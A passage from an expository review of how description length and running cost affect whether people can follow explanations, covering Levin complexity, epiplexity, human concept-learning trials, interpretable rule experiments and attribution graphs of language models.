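where |p| is the length of program p in bits, and p again ranges over the programs that produce x. The logarithm makes sense for a computer that has to find the program by trial and error. There are about 2^|p| candidates of that length, and running each for t(p) steps takes 2^|p| × t(p) steps altogether. The logarithm of that product is |p| + log2 t(p). One more bit of length doubles the number of candidates, so it costs as much as doubling the running time.

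A reader is given a description that someone has already found, and has to carry it out. A million steps add only about 20 bits to Levin's measure, the equivalent of two or three characters of text, but a person taking one step a second without sleeping would need 11.6 days to complete them.

| Steps | Addition to Levin's cost | Time at one step a second | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
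| 60 | 5.9 bits | 1 minute | 0.06 microseconds |
| 3,600 | 11.8 bits | 1 hour | 3.6 microseconds |
| 1 million | 19.9 bits | 11.6 days | 1 millisecond |
| 2.9 billion | 31.4 bits | 92 years | 2.9 seconds |

The last row is roughly the number of multiplications needed to run the modulo-113 network on every pair of inputs.

Levin's cost can therefore rank descriptions in the wrong order for people. Suppose one program is 100 bits long and takes a million steps, and another is 140 bits long and takes ten steps. Their Levin costs are about 120 and 143, so the first program ranks better. But a reader who carries out one step per second would accept five more characters to save 11 days of work.

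A more realistic formula for a reader would add up the time. Someone who reads 25 characters a second takes in about 200 bits a second at 8 bits per character. If each step also takes a second, then

time in seconds = bits read / 200 + steps carried out

By this formula, a million steps count as much as reading 200 million bits, or ten copies of Thompson's table. The formula counts only the bits a person reads, because someone who looks up one chess position doesn't need to read the other 4 million entries. It leaves out how much the person has to remember between steps. Memory is often the main obstacle in chess, where players lose track of a search after a few moves and replies.

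### Descriptions for an observer with limited time

Instead of putting a price on time, a measure can set a limit on it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, start from the two-part code but allow only programs that finish within a time limit T. Each program P assigns a probability P(X) to the data X, and sending the data with the help of those predictions takes log2 1/P(X) bits. The best program P* is the one that minimises

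|P| + the average of log2 1/P(X)

The length of P* is the *epiplexity* of the data, the amount of structure that an observer with this much time can extract. The second term, calculated for P*, is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that still looks random to that observer. Coin tosses have high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity. Data that are always either 010101... or 101010... have very little of either.

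Pseudorandom numbers show how this differs from the other measures. A pseudorandom generator is a short program that stretches a random seed of, say, 256 bits into a much longer string, such as a million bits. The shortest description of the output is little longer than the seed and the generator together, and because the generator runs quickly, the output also scores low on Levin's measure. But nobody who lacks the seed can tell a secure generator's output from coin tosses in a feasible amount of time. Finzi and colleagues prove that, for such an observer, the output has nearly the maximum possible time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. This describes the position of someone studying an unfamiliar network better than Levin's measure does, because a short explanation that runs quickly may exist but be too hard to find.

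A time limit can also make the best description longer. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid turn on and off according to a few simple rules. An observer with unlimited time needs only these rules and the starting grid to predict what happens. But the rules produce shapes that move and collide in regular ways, such as small travelling patterns called gliders. An observer with too little time to work out every cell can predict more by learning how these shapes behave, and a program that contains this knowledge is longer than the rules.

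The stages in Michie's endgame work the same way. Players need them unless they can search to the end. This is a good theoretical reason to expect that descriptions people can follow will often be longer than the shortest ones, because they contain concepts that make up for the steps people cannot carry out.

However, epiplexity does not pick out those descriptions. The best program within the time limit may be as hard to follow as Beal's 48 rules. In practice, Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks and measure time in arithmetic operations. Their simplest estimate of epiplexity adds up how far a network's error stays above its final value during training. A network trained on the Game of Life might well learn about gliders, but that knowledge would be in its weights, where a person would still have to find it.

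The definition also treats all programs within the limit as equally easy to run. It can include other limits, such as one on memory, but it has no term for whether a reader has the concepts the program uses.

### What a player has to keep in mind

Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, proposed a running cost meant for people. They worked with noughts and crosses and with rules written as logic programs, which consist of statements such as "a position is won in one move if some move leads to a finished win". Their *cognitive cost* adds up everything that appears while the rules run:

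- An unknown, or a final verdict of true or false, costs 1.
- A constant costs 1 for each character.
- A statement costs 1 plus the cost of everything it refers to.

For example, suppose a player wants to find one legal move. The board has nine squares, each with a cross, a nought or nothing, so its description counts as 10, with 9 for the squares and 1 for the board itself. The question "which board can I reach from this one?" contains the word for a move, the current board and an unknown, so it counts as 1 + 10 + 1 = 12. The answer contains the word for a move and both boards, so it counts as 1 + 10 + 10 = 21. The verdict that the move is legal adds 1, for a total of 34.

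This measure has no logarithm, so each new step adds its full amount, which suits people better than Levin's formula. But it counts all nine squares of the board as symbols to be read again, while a player sees a single new cross.

Ai and colleagues compared two programs that play the game well. One, learned by the MIGO system, uses only two basic concepts, making a move and recognising a finished win. To win in two moves, it looks for a move after which the opponent can neither win immediately nor prevent it from winning on its next turn. With five empty squares, this can require checking 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 sequences of moves.

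The other system, MIPlain, also uses the concept of a *pair*, which is two marks of one player in a line whose third square is empty. Its rule for winning in two moves is to make a move that leaves the player with exactly two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one. When five squares are empty, the player has to examine only five boards.

The extra concept thus replaces a search. By the researchers' measure, the MIPlain program takes less work to run for wins in two or three moves, but not for wins in one. The measure exaggerates the saving because it treats counting pairs as a single statement, even though a player has to look along all eight lines of the board to count them.

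From this, Ai and colleagues predicted a *cognitive window* with two limits. They expected an explanation to do harm if its rule was too complex to learn, and to help only if applying the rule took sufficiently less mental work than solving the problem with the fewest concepts.

They measured complexity by the number of possible rules a learner would have to choose among. If there are m templates for a clause, p basic concepts and at most j conditions per clause, a rule with n clauses is one of

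m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

possibilities. With their values of four templates, two concepts and two conditions, this comes to 2^(5n), so it takes 5 bits to specify each clause. Their limit on complexity is therefore a limit on description length.

### A trial in which explanations helped and harmed

Most adults know how to play noughts and crosses, so Ai and colleagues disguised it. In their Island Game, players capture territories on three islands and win by holding either a whole island or three examples of the same resource. The nine territories correspond to the squares and the winning combinations to the lines, but the territories are not arranged in a grid.

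All participants learned the rules and the concept of a pair, then answered 15 questions about the best move, five each for positions that the player could win in one, two or three moves. In training, they then chose between two possible moves in each of nine positions and learned which one was right. Half also saw explanations in words and pictures, based on the MIPlain program, of why the right move worked and the wrong one did not. Everyone then answered rotated and flipped versions of the first 15 questions.

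The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, 29 with explanations and 29 without.

| Moves needed to win | Clauses in the rule | Running cost compared with the MIGO program | Effect of explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | No lower | None detected |
| Two | 2 | Lower | Better answers (p = 0.028) |
| Three | 7 | Lower | Worse answers (p = 0.005) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect.

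Ai and colleagues concluded that both limits of the cognitive window were real. But the evidence for a limit on the work needed to run a program is indirect, because no participant saw the MIGO program, which served only as a benchmark in the calculations. The trial therefore did not compare people who had an easy-to-follow description of a strategy with people who had a more laborious description of the same strategy. It also did not test the value of the shortcut, because everyone had learned about pairs beforehand.

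The remaining result, the lack of a benefit for wins in one move, agrees with the prediction, but a small effect could easily go undetected in a group of 29. A simpler explanation is that people who know the rules gain little from being told to make the move that completes a line.

The harm came from a rule that was too long. The rule for winning in three moves took less work to run than the MIGO program, so it was within the limit on work, but its seven clauses take 35 bits. From participants' written descriptions of their strategies, the researchers estimated the limit on length at about two clauses (10 bits) for the online group and four (20 bits) for a group of university students. No participant gave a good description of the three-move strategy. The researchers suggest that people learned only part of the rule and played worse as a result.

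This makes length a reasonable explanation, but not a certain one. The researchers estimated the limit from answers collected in the same study, so they did not predict exactly where harm would begin. A three-move win also requires looking further ahead than a two-move win, so the longest rule was also the hardest to carry out.

The results may also not apply beyond average beginners. The 58 people were selected from a sample of 90 because their first scores were close to average, which left out people who already played well or who struggled with the interface. This selection did not depend on the explanations. The corresponding analysis of students included only nine, two of them without explanations, which is too few to show anything. A common correction for testing three kinds of position requires a p-value below 0.017, and the harmful effect meets that threshold but the beneficial effect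 does not.

The researchers earlier ran three trials with ordinary noughts and crosses, among British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers. None showed a consistent effect. The researchers attribute this to the adults' experience of the game and to the children being overwhelmed by information. Both explanations are plausible, but they also mean the positive result depends on one game and one group.

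The trial supports a limit on how long an explanation people can follow at least as well as it supports a limit on how many steps they can carry out. Researchers could separate the two by teaching the same two-move strategy to one group as a search and to another as a rule about pairs, using descriptions of equal length.

### Networks trained to have short decision trees

The work on endgames looked for readable descriptions of problems that a computer had already solved. Training can instead produce a network that has such a description from the start. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sparsity*, did this with a method called *tree regularisation*. They build a decision tree that imitates the network's outputs and count how many questions the tree asks, on average, before it reaches a verdict. Training then minimises

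prediction error + λ × average number of questions

where λ sets how much accuracy the network may give up for a simpler tree. The second term is a direct measure of running cost, because someone using the tree answers only the questions on one path.

Like the rank of a matrix, the number of questions changes in jumps, so the researchers cannot minimise it directly. They train a second, small network to estimate this number from the main network's weights, and minimise the smooth estimate instead. As the weights change, they build new trees and retrain the second network.

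They tested the method on medical records and speech, among other data. When the networks had to be simple enough for a small decision tree to imitate, those trained with the method predicted better than those trained with ordinary penalties on the size of the weights.

The tree copies the network's outputs, so it describes the input-output rule and not the mechanism, and the description is only approximate. The average number of questions can also hide difficult cases. If one question settles 90% of cases and the other 10% need 21 questions, the average is only three, but someone who wants to know why the network made an unusual decision may have to answer all 21.

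The average number of tests a reader must carry out also depends on their order. One of Shapiro's trees uses five tests in a row to decide whether Black can delay the pawn. Based on the published counts of how many positions each test settles, a reader needs about 4.5 tests on average. Putting the tests that settle the most positions first would reduce this to 4.2 or less without changing the tree's length.

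But the quickest order of tests may not give the right reasons. Shapiro found two positions in which White was already checkmated. The rules correctly classified them as not won for White, but only because a test for something else applied first, so a player who read the explanation would have learned the wrong reason.

Many networks are also too complex for a single small tree to imitate. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues therefore divided the possible inputs into regions in advance and trained the network so that a separate small tree could imitate it in each. Together the trees may be longer than a single tree, but a reader explaining one case needs only the tree for its region. Like Michie's division of an endgame into stages, this approach relies on someone who knows the subject to choose a division that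 makes sense to the reader.

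## What trials with readers show about length

Many of the readability judgements above came from the people who built the descriptions. Other researchers have varied the length or form of a rule and measured how well people coped with it. The best evidence that length matters comes from experiments on how people learn concepts from examples.

### The shortest rule for a species of amoeba

Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, asked people to learn imaginary species of amoeba. The amoebas differed in three or four features of their nuclei, and each feature had two possible values. For example, suppose the nuclei can be small or large, pale or dark, and round or angular. That makes eight kinds of amoeba, and a species might consist of these four:

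- small, pale and round
- small, pale and angular
- large, dark and round
- large, dark and angular

The list mentions 12 feature values. Write S, P and R for small, pale and round, a dash for "not", a plus sign for "or", and letters side by side for "and". The list then becomes

SPR + SPR′ + S′P′R + S′P′R′ = SP(R + R′) + S′P′(R + R′) = SP + S′P′

The last step works because every amoeba is either round or not round, so shape makes no difference. The remaining rule, "small and pale, or large and dark", contains only four values. Feldman calls the number of values in the shortest such rule the concept's *Boolean complexity*, which is a rough description length. Naming one of the six possible values takes about 2.6 bits (log2 6), so the list takes 31 bits and the rule about 10, before counting the "ands" and "ors".

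Participants saw all the members and non-members of a species of amoeba on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds. They then saw the amoebas one at a time and pressed a button to say whether each belonged. The experiment covered 41 types of concept in six families. Between 20 and 57 people worked on each family, 215 in all.

People made more mistakes as Boolean complexity rose. Two factors together explained about half of the variation in difficulty: complexity and whether the species was the smaller or the larger group. For example, "small and pale" picks out two of the eight amoebas, and "large or dark" picks out the other six. Both rules mention two values, but people learn the first more easily. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird (2013), in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, attribute almost 20% of the variation to group size, which leaves about 30% for length.

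Feldman concluded from his data that people learn a concept successfully "to the degree that the concept can be faithfully compressed". Chater (2000), in *The logic of human learning*, called the result important but noted its restricted domain and asked how far it would extend to other kinds of learning. Fass and Feldman (2002), in *Categorization Under Complexity*, then tested categories defined on two dimensions, some highly irregular, and found that minimum description length accounted well for those too.

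The participants had to find a regularity in examples and remember it for a minute or so, without seeing a formula. This is closer to looking for patterns in a network's activations than to reading a finished description of the network.

### Shorter formulas, worse predictions

No fast method is known for finding the shortest formula, so Feldman used shortcuts. Vigo applied a more thorough procedure in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (2006) and found shorter formulas for some of the concepts. *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning* (Vigo, 2009) reports that 9 of the 41 published values were too high.

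The third concept in the table below is one of the nine. Feldman's formula for it amounts to "small but not both dark and angular, or large, pale and angular", which uses six values. "Small and round, or pale and angular" describes the same four amoebas with four values.

The six concepts in the table form a family that psychologists have used as a benchmark since 1961. Learners find the first concept easiest, followed by the second. The next three are about equally hard, and the last is the hardest. The final two columns give rival measures of difficulty.

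| Rule for the species | Feldman's length | True shortest length | Mental models | Vigo's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.66 |
| Small and pale, or large and dark | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Small and round, or pale and angular | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2.14 |
| At least two of small, pale and round | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2.14 |
| Large if dark and angular, otherwise small | 6 | 6 | 3 | 2.34 |
| An even number of large, dark and angular | 10 | 10 | 4 | 4.00 |

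Feldman's lengths match the order of difficulty exactly. The true shortest lengths do not, because they give the second and third concepts the same length and give different lengths to the three that people find about equally hard. So the formulas that were too long predicted difficulty better than the shortest ones. Perhaps people also settle for a rule that is short enough. But as Vigo notes, Feldman later accepted that people may not simplify rules the way his original method did.

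Vigo's own measure is based on symmetry. Take every member of a species, change one feature, and see what share of them still belong. For the species "small", changing the colour or the shape leaves every amoeba in the species, and changing the size removes them all, so the three shares are 0, 1 and 1. For the last species in the table, changing any one feature removes every member, so the shares are all 0. If s1, s2 and s3 are the shares, the values in the table follow from

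complexity = number of members / (1 + √(s1² + s2² + s3²))

which gives 4 / (1 + √2) = 1.66 for the first species and 4 / 1 = 4 for the last.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird think that learners picture the possible members of a category and merge any that differ only in an irrelevant feature. They call these pictures *mental models* and predict difficulty from the number left after merging. For "small and round, or pale and angular", the four members merge into two. By their figures, this count explains 57% of the variation in Feldman's data, about 15 percentage points more than Vigo's measure and about 8 more than a later measure of Feldman's. That last lead is not large, and they are comparing their own theory with its competitors. They also found that Feldman's later measure explains some variation that theirs misses.

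The number of mental models is a kind of length, since it counts the alternatives in an "either this or that" description. The evidence therefore still favours some connection between length and difficulty, though not the shortest description in particular. Even the best of these measures leaves more than 40% of the variation unexplained.

### Short in whose language?

All of these formula lengths are for rules that may contain only "and", "or" and "not". Goodwin and Johnson-Laird ask why a rule should not also contain "or else", meaning one or the other but not both. With "or else", the rule for the hardest species shrinks from ten values to three, which makes it shorter than the rules for some species that people find much easier.

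When people describe a concept themselves, they use more than "and", "or" and "not". In an experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird review, participants had to learn which positions of three switches turned on a light, and then explain the rule. Only 2% of the explanations were the shortest possible formulas. Many participants counted switches or said that two of them were "in the same position". In a second experiment, one rule was that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off. Participants found this concept easy, although every theory predicted that it would be hard. Its formula mentions six values, but the word "all" lets English speakers describe it briefly.

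The decoder here is the set of concepts the learner already has. In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) tried to infer those concepts from how people learn. They told 1,596 people online that "wudsy", a word in an alien language, applied to some of the objects in a set. Each set had up to five shapes of varying colour and size. For each of up to 25 sets, participants guessed which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers. There were 108 possible meanings, such as "circle or blue" and "the same shape as a blue object".

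The researchers then wrote programs that learn from the same sets and favor rules that are short in a given language. They tried different languages and checked which one best predicted people's guesses on sequences of sets not used to adjust the programs. The language with the fewest basic concepts had a single connective, "not both". It can express any Boolean rule, but it makes many ordinary rules long. For example, "A or B" becomes "not both (not both A and A) and (not both B and B)".

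The language that best fitted people's guesses had more connectives than it needed, and ways to say "every object" and "there is an object". "The only object in the set" was among the easiest meanings to learn, although "and", "or" and "not" applied to one object's features cannot express it. "Circle or blue but not both" was harder to learn than "circle or blue".

Piantadosi and colleagues take it as established that learners prefer short rules, and use this preference to infer the language in which learners express them. This is reasonable, and the programs' guesses closely followed people's. But it means that length predicts difficulty well only after researchers have fitted the language to the learners. Nobody has done this for readers of network descriptions, so the bit count of such a description depends on a language that the researcher chose for other reasons.

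### Menus for aliens

The learners in those experiments had to discover a rule. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, gave people the rule and measured how well they could use it. Each rule was a *decision set*, a list of lines that each give a condition and a conclusion. Machine-learning programs can produce such lists, but the researchers wrote these by hand to control every detail.

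Participants read that a computer had studied the food preferences of some aliens. A line might give the rule that if an alien is calm, or if it is nodding and the weather is sunny, it wants spices, or vegetables with grains. A dictionary on the same screen listed which foods were grains, which were spices and so on. In a second version of each experiment, the rules matched symptoms to medicines. Each question concerned a different alien, so participants could not rely on what they had learned from the last one.

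There were three kinds of question, which correspond closely to the three senses of following a description. Participants had to work out what the alien would accept (carrying out the steps), say whether it would accept a given meal (checking), or say whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed (predicting). Three experiments, each in a food version and a medical version, varied a different property of the rules:

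- The first used lists of 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each conclusion.
- The second introduced 1, 3 or 5 new concepts, which were combinations of conditions that recurred in the list. Some lists defined a name for each combination and then used the name, and others wrote the combination out in full every time.
- The third repeated the same conditions in 2, 3, 4 or 5 places.

Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept the 367 who got a full set of practice questions right and took no long breaks. The table shows how many seconds, on average, each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

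| Change | Medical version | Food version |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| One more term in each conclusion | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| One more new concept | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Named concepts instead of written-out ones | 13.0 | 7.9 |
| One more repetition of a condition | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| A "would the answer change?" question instead of working out the answer (first experiment) | 21.0 | 13.7 |

The effects of new concepts and of naming them were statistically clear in both versions, while repetition had no clear effect in either. Size had a clear effect only in the medical version, according to the p-values in Lage and colleagues' table, although they write that it was the food version.

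Lengthening the list from 2 lines to 10 added only about 8 or 9 seconds, or roughly one second per extra line. Reading a line of about 60 characters in full takes 2.4 seconds at 25 characters a second, so participants were apparently skimming for the line that applied. Going from one new concept to five added about 24 seconds. Participants could not skim the concepts in the same way, because the researchers had made sure that every concept affected the answer.

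### Time, accuracy and preference

None of these changes to the rules had a statistically clear effect on accuracy. The number of terms in each conclusion came closest to having one. In the medical version, going from two terms to five would lower the accuracy of a reader who gets 90% right to about 86%, but with so many comparisons, an effect of that size could be due to chance.

Lage and colleagues suggest that participants took longer over hard rules instead of getting them wrong because they had been told to put accuracy first and speed second. The selection of participants could also have contributed, since most of the 59% left out of the analysis had made mistakes during practice.

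Another likely reason is that the rules stayed on the screen. Feldman's participants had to answer from memory, and so did the players in the Island Game, who did worse after seeing an explanation with seven clauses. In both studies, greater length went with more mistakes. If this is the reason, length does more harm to people who must remember a description than to people who can keep looking at it. None of these studies compared the two situations directly.

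Length can affect accuracy in other settings. Lage and colleagues cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which people found it harder to predict a house-price model's output accurately when the explanation was longer. They also cite two studies in which larger models were sometimes easier to interpret.

The kind of question affected accuracy more than anything about the rules. Participants did worse when asked whether an answer would change than when asked to work one out. In the first medical experiment, this difference would lower a reader's accuracy from 95% to about 82%. The main reason people need a description of a network is to predict the effect of a change, and this was the hardest task even with rules of ten lines or fewer.

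Participants also rated how hard each set of rules was to use, from 1 for very easy to 5 for very hard. Eight extra lines raised the rating by about 0.4, and four extra concepts raised it by 0.7 to 1.0. The ratings mostly agreed with the times. But Lage and colleagues point out that Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so participants earned more per hour on rules they could finish quickly and had a reason to prefer them.

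Lage and colleagues mention a study by Bussone and colleagues of computer advice for doctors, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but made people rely on the system too much. Short explanations, or none, had the opposite effects.

### New names and familiar words

Participants were 8 to 13 seconds slower when the rules used named concepts. This surprised Lage and colleagues, because people usually expect a complicated rule to be easier once it is split into named parts, as programmers do with code. The researchers suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan, and that highlighting might solve the problem.

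The effort of learning a name could also explain this result. Each name appeared only twice after its definition before the participant moved on to another alien with different rules, which is about the worst case for a new name. The result does not show that names would slow down someone who studies one network for months, or many networks that share the same concepts.

Longer names had the opposite effect in the code-reading experiments by Hofmeister and colleagues, where whole-word names, made of words the programmers already knew, helped them find defects. The two findings are compatible if a name helps when it connects a description to something familiar and slows the reader down when the reader has to learn it. In both cases, what the reader already knows matters more than the number of characters.

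A feature label such as "start of an emoticon" consists of familiar words, so readers can use it at once. They may also read too much into it, a risk that Hewitt and colleagues describe.

### Explanations that were easy to misread

*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested whether readers notice what an explanation leaves out. The researchers showed 200 people in the United Kingdom explanations of simple models that predict whether someone has a high risk of a disease. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning. The models were small enough that the researchers could be sure every explanation was correct, so any misunderstanding came from the reader.

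Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- a bar chart of how important each measurement, such as glucose, is to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction changes as two measurements vary
- a sentence saying that the person would have had a low risk if two measurements had been different
- the model itself, as an equation or a decision tree.

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them. For example, the bar chart shows how much the model uses body mass index (BMI) and insulin, but not whether higher values raise or lower the predicted risk. The correct answer to "increasing one's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk" is therefore "cannot infer".

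When an explanation gave enough information to judge a statement, participants were right 85% of the time with the map, 68% with the bar chart, 53% with the sentence and 50% with the full model. Guessing would give 33%. The sentence, which was the shortest explanation, did about as badly as the full model, and participants rated both harder to understand than the chart and the map.

Participants did much worse on the statements that the explanations did not settle. Their best result was 39%, with the sentence. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it for fewer than two on average. Those who wrongly drew a conclusion from the bar chart or the full model were also more confident than those who recognised that they could not draw one.

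Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their results only partly support this. Participants were significantly better at spotting the limits of the sentence than those of the other three explanations. But they were not significantly better at spotting the limits of the full model than those of the chart or the map, even though they understood the full model least. Participants who understood more of the information in the explanations were no worse at noticing what was missing.

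The firmer finding is that readers fill gaps whatever kind of explanation they have, and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they have done so. The study varied the kind of explanation, not its length, so it can't show whether shortening an explanation makes this worse. It does give a reason to distinguish lossless compression, such as a zip file, from a summary, which leaves out things that a reader may replace with guesses. Xuan and colleagues suggest stating an explanation's limits. Adding that the chart does not show direction would make the description longer and might prevent the mistake, although they did not test this.

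### From ten lines to ten thousand pieces

None of these trials used a description of a neural network's mechanism, and the work on compact proofs, sparse dictionaries and parameter decompositions did not include tests with readers either. The results on amoebas and aliens can still suggest what to expect for neural networks, but the two cases differ in several ways.

The rules in the trials were exact, and they used ordinary words or words defined on the screen. A description of a large network is approximate, and many of its parts have only tentative labels, so it is probably harder to follow than the trials suggest. However, participants spent only minutes on a rule. An interpretability researcher may spend months on a network and could learn concepts that would only hinder someone answering a quick question, so researchers can probably manage more than the participants could.

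The finding most likely to carry over to network descriptions is that some kinds of length slow readers more than others. Researchers often score explanations automatically because tests with people are slow and expensive. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) call evaluation with people the gold standard, but they review 362 publications on automatic measures, which they sort by seven desirable qualities, including parsimony. A plain count of lines would be a poor measure of parsimony for the people in Lage and colleagues' experiments, because a new concept took them as long as five or six extra lines. Counting each new concept as five or six lines would fit those readers better, and a similar trial could test whether it also fits readers of network descriptions.

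In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, about 205 pieces matter for each token. If a reader needed 6 seconds for each piece, as participants did for each new concept in the alien rules, following the model through a single token would take about 20 minutes. The true time would probably be longer, because the participants never had to deal with more than five new concepts at once and had exact rules for combining them.

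## Circuit diagrams and plain-text descriptions of language models

In 2025 the AI company Anthropic published a method for diagramming the steps behind a single token of a language model's output. Its developers reported that when the method works, they usually understand the overall picture after one to two hours with a diagram. The diagrams are long, and so are the plain English descriptions of activations that Anthropic introduced a year later. People can understand many of the parts of both, so they are a good test of how long a description can be and still be useful to a reader.

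### What an attribution graph contains

A language model alternates between attention layers, which move information from one token to another, and layers of neurons, which process each token separately. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) train a *cross-layer transcoder* to imitate the neuron layers. Like a sparse autoencoder, it has a large dictionary of features. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of every neuron layer from that layer onward. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, has 30 million features, and about 235 are active on each token.

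An *attribution graph* describes how the model arrived at one output token for one prompt. It has four kinds of node:

- the tokens of the prompt
- the features active on each of those tokens
- the candidate output tokens
- errors, which stand for whatever the neuron layers did that the features fail to reproduce.

An edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. If feature s has activation a and its connection to feature t has weight w, the strength of the edge is

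A = a × w

A feature with activation 3 adds 1.5 to the input of the next feature if the connection between them has weight 0.5. A feature's total input is the sum of these contributions, and the feature is active if that total passes a threshold.

This simple addition works only because the researchers copy the attention patterns from the original run and hold them fixed. These patterns determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. With the patterns fixed and the errors included, the graph reproduces the model's output on that prompt exactly. Without the errors, in a test on a smaller model, the transcoder's most likely next token matched the original model's only half of the time.

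### From millions of edges to a few boxes

Even for a short prompt, the full graph can have millions of edges. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. It typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces by 20% the share of the behaviour that the graph explains.

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. In a graph with 300 nodes and 20,000 edges, naming the two ends of an edge takes 16.5 bits, so listing all the edges takes 330,000 bits, about as many as 20 pages of text. Recording the strength of each edge would take more.

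Ameisen and colleagues give figures for one prompt at four levels of pruning. Completeness measures how much of the most important nodes' input the graph accounts for.

| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 27 | 58% |
| 55 | 70% |
| 137 | 83% |
| 236 | 87% |

Going from 27 nodes to 55 adds 12 percentage points, while going from 137 to 236 adds only 4. On average, each node added in the second step explains about a tenth as much as one added in the first, but a reader still has to work out what it stands for.

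The researchers then shorten the graph further by hand, merging nodes that play the same part on this prompt into *supernodes*. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, for example, three features respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but all that matters here is that the word starts with D. The researchers also tried to group nodes automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed, so making the graph readable depends on a person's judgement about which differences matter.

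Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave out necessary but dull parts of the graph when they make their final diagrams. In an addition problem, for instance, many features only indicate that the prompt contains mathematics. Because of these omissions, they chose not to measure how much of the behaviour the diagrams explain, so the diagrams are incomplete by an unknown amount.

### From Dallas to Austin

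*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies the method to a prompt that asks for the capital of whichever state Dallas is in, without naming the state. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers "Austin". The model could have memorised this answer, or it could first identify the state as Texas and then recall the capital of Texas.

The graph contains both a two-step route and a shortcut from Dallas to Austin. In the two-step route, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. Together, the Texas and capital-city features activate features that favour the word "Austin". The shortcut consists of direct edges from Dallas to Austin.

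After settling on the groups and their labels, the researchers checked this by changing activations in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, found using the same question about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

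This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real. Someone could have predicted the change from Austin to Sacramento from the diagram alone, but not from knowing only that the model answers "Austin".

Predictions from a diagram can also be slightly wrong. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one set of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 to get the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the 9 in 59 should give 92, because 6 plus 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

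The labels in this example are unusually reliable because the researchers could plot each feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. When they had earlier labelled features from samples of text, they made several mistakes, such as labelling a feature for "6 plus 9" as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They expect labels to be less reliable for subjects like the many kinds of refusal, where nobody can list every case.

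### How often a reader gets a satisfying account

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In those cases, a trained person could identify key mechanisms in under ten minutes. The overall picture took one to two hours, and checking the mechanisms took longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a similar figure, a few hours, for prompts of only tens of words.

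These times come from the experience of experts using a tool they built themselves, not from a trial. Lindsey and colleagues add that the raw graphs were not much use without an interactive display. Neuronpedia, an online platform for interpretability tools, describes how researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI, Google DeepMind and elsewhere have since replicated and extended the method.

Each graph covers one output token. Spending an hour and a half on every token of a 1,000-token answer would take about nine months of full-time work, and at the reported rate, three-quarters of the graphs would be unsatisfying. A reader would instead study only the important tokens, but would need a way to identify them.

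Many failures have nothing to do with length. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question, but it doesn't show why the model chose that option, because the model selects 1945 through its attention patterns, which the method takes as given. In the graph for a garbled request for malicious software, almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. Readers could not have found the missing explanation by studying either graph for longer.

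A graph can also be easier to read because it leaves out real steps. In one example, the average path from prompt to output was 3.7 edges long with a separate transcoder for each layer, compared with 2.3 for the cross-layer version. For a prompt about Copenhagen, the layer-by-layer graph contained a chain of Copenhagen features only, each activating the next. The cross-layer graph merged them, which removed a lot of repetition. But some of the Copenhagen features had also activated a Denmark feature, and the two groups then strengthened each other from layer to layer, which the shorter graph does not show. If the original model works that way, the shorter graph is less faithful.

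### Networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to have a simple description instead of simplifying the description of an ordinary one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this at OpenAI with small language models trained on Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

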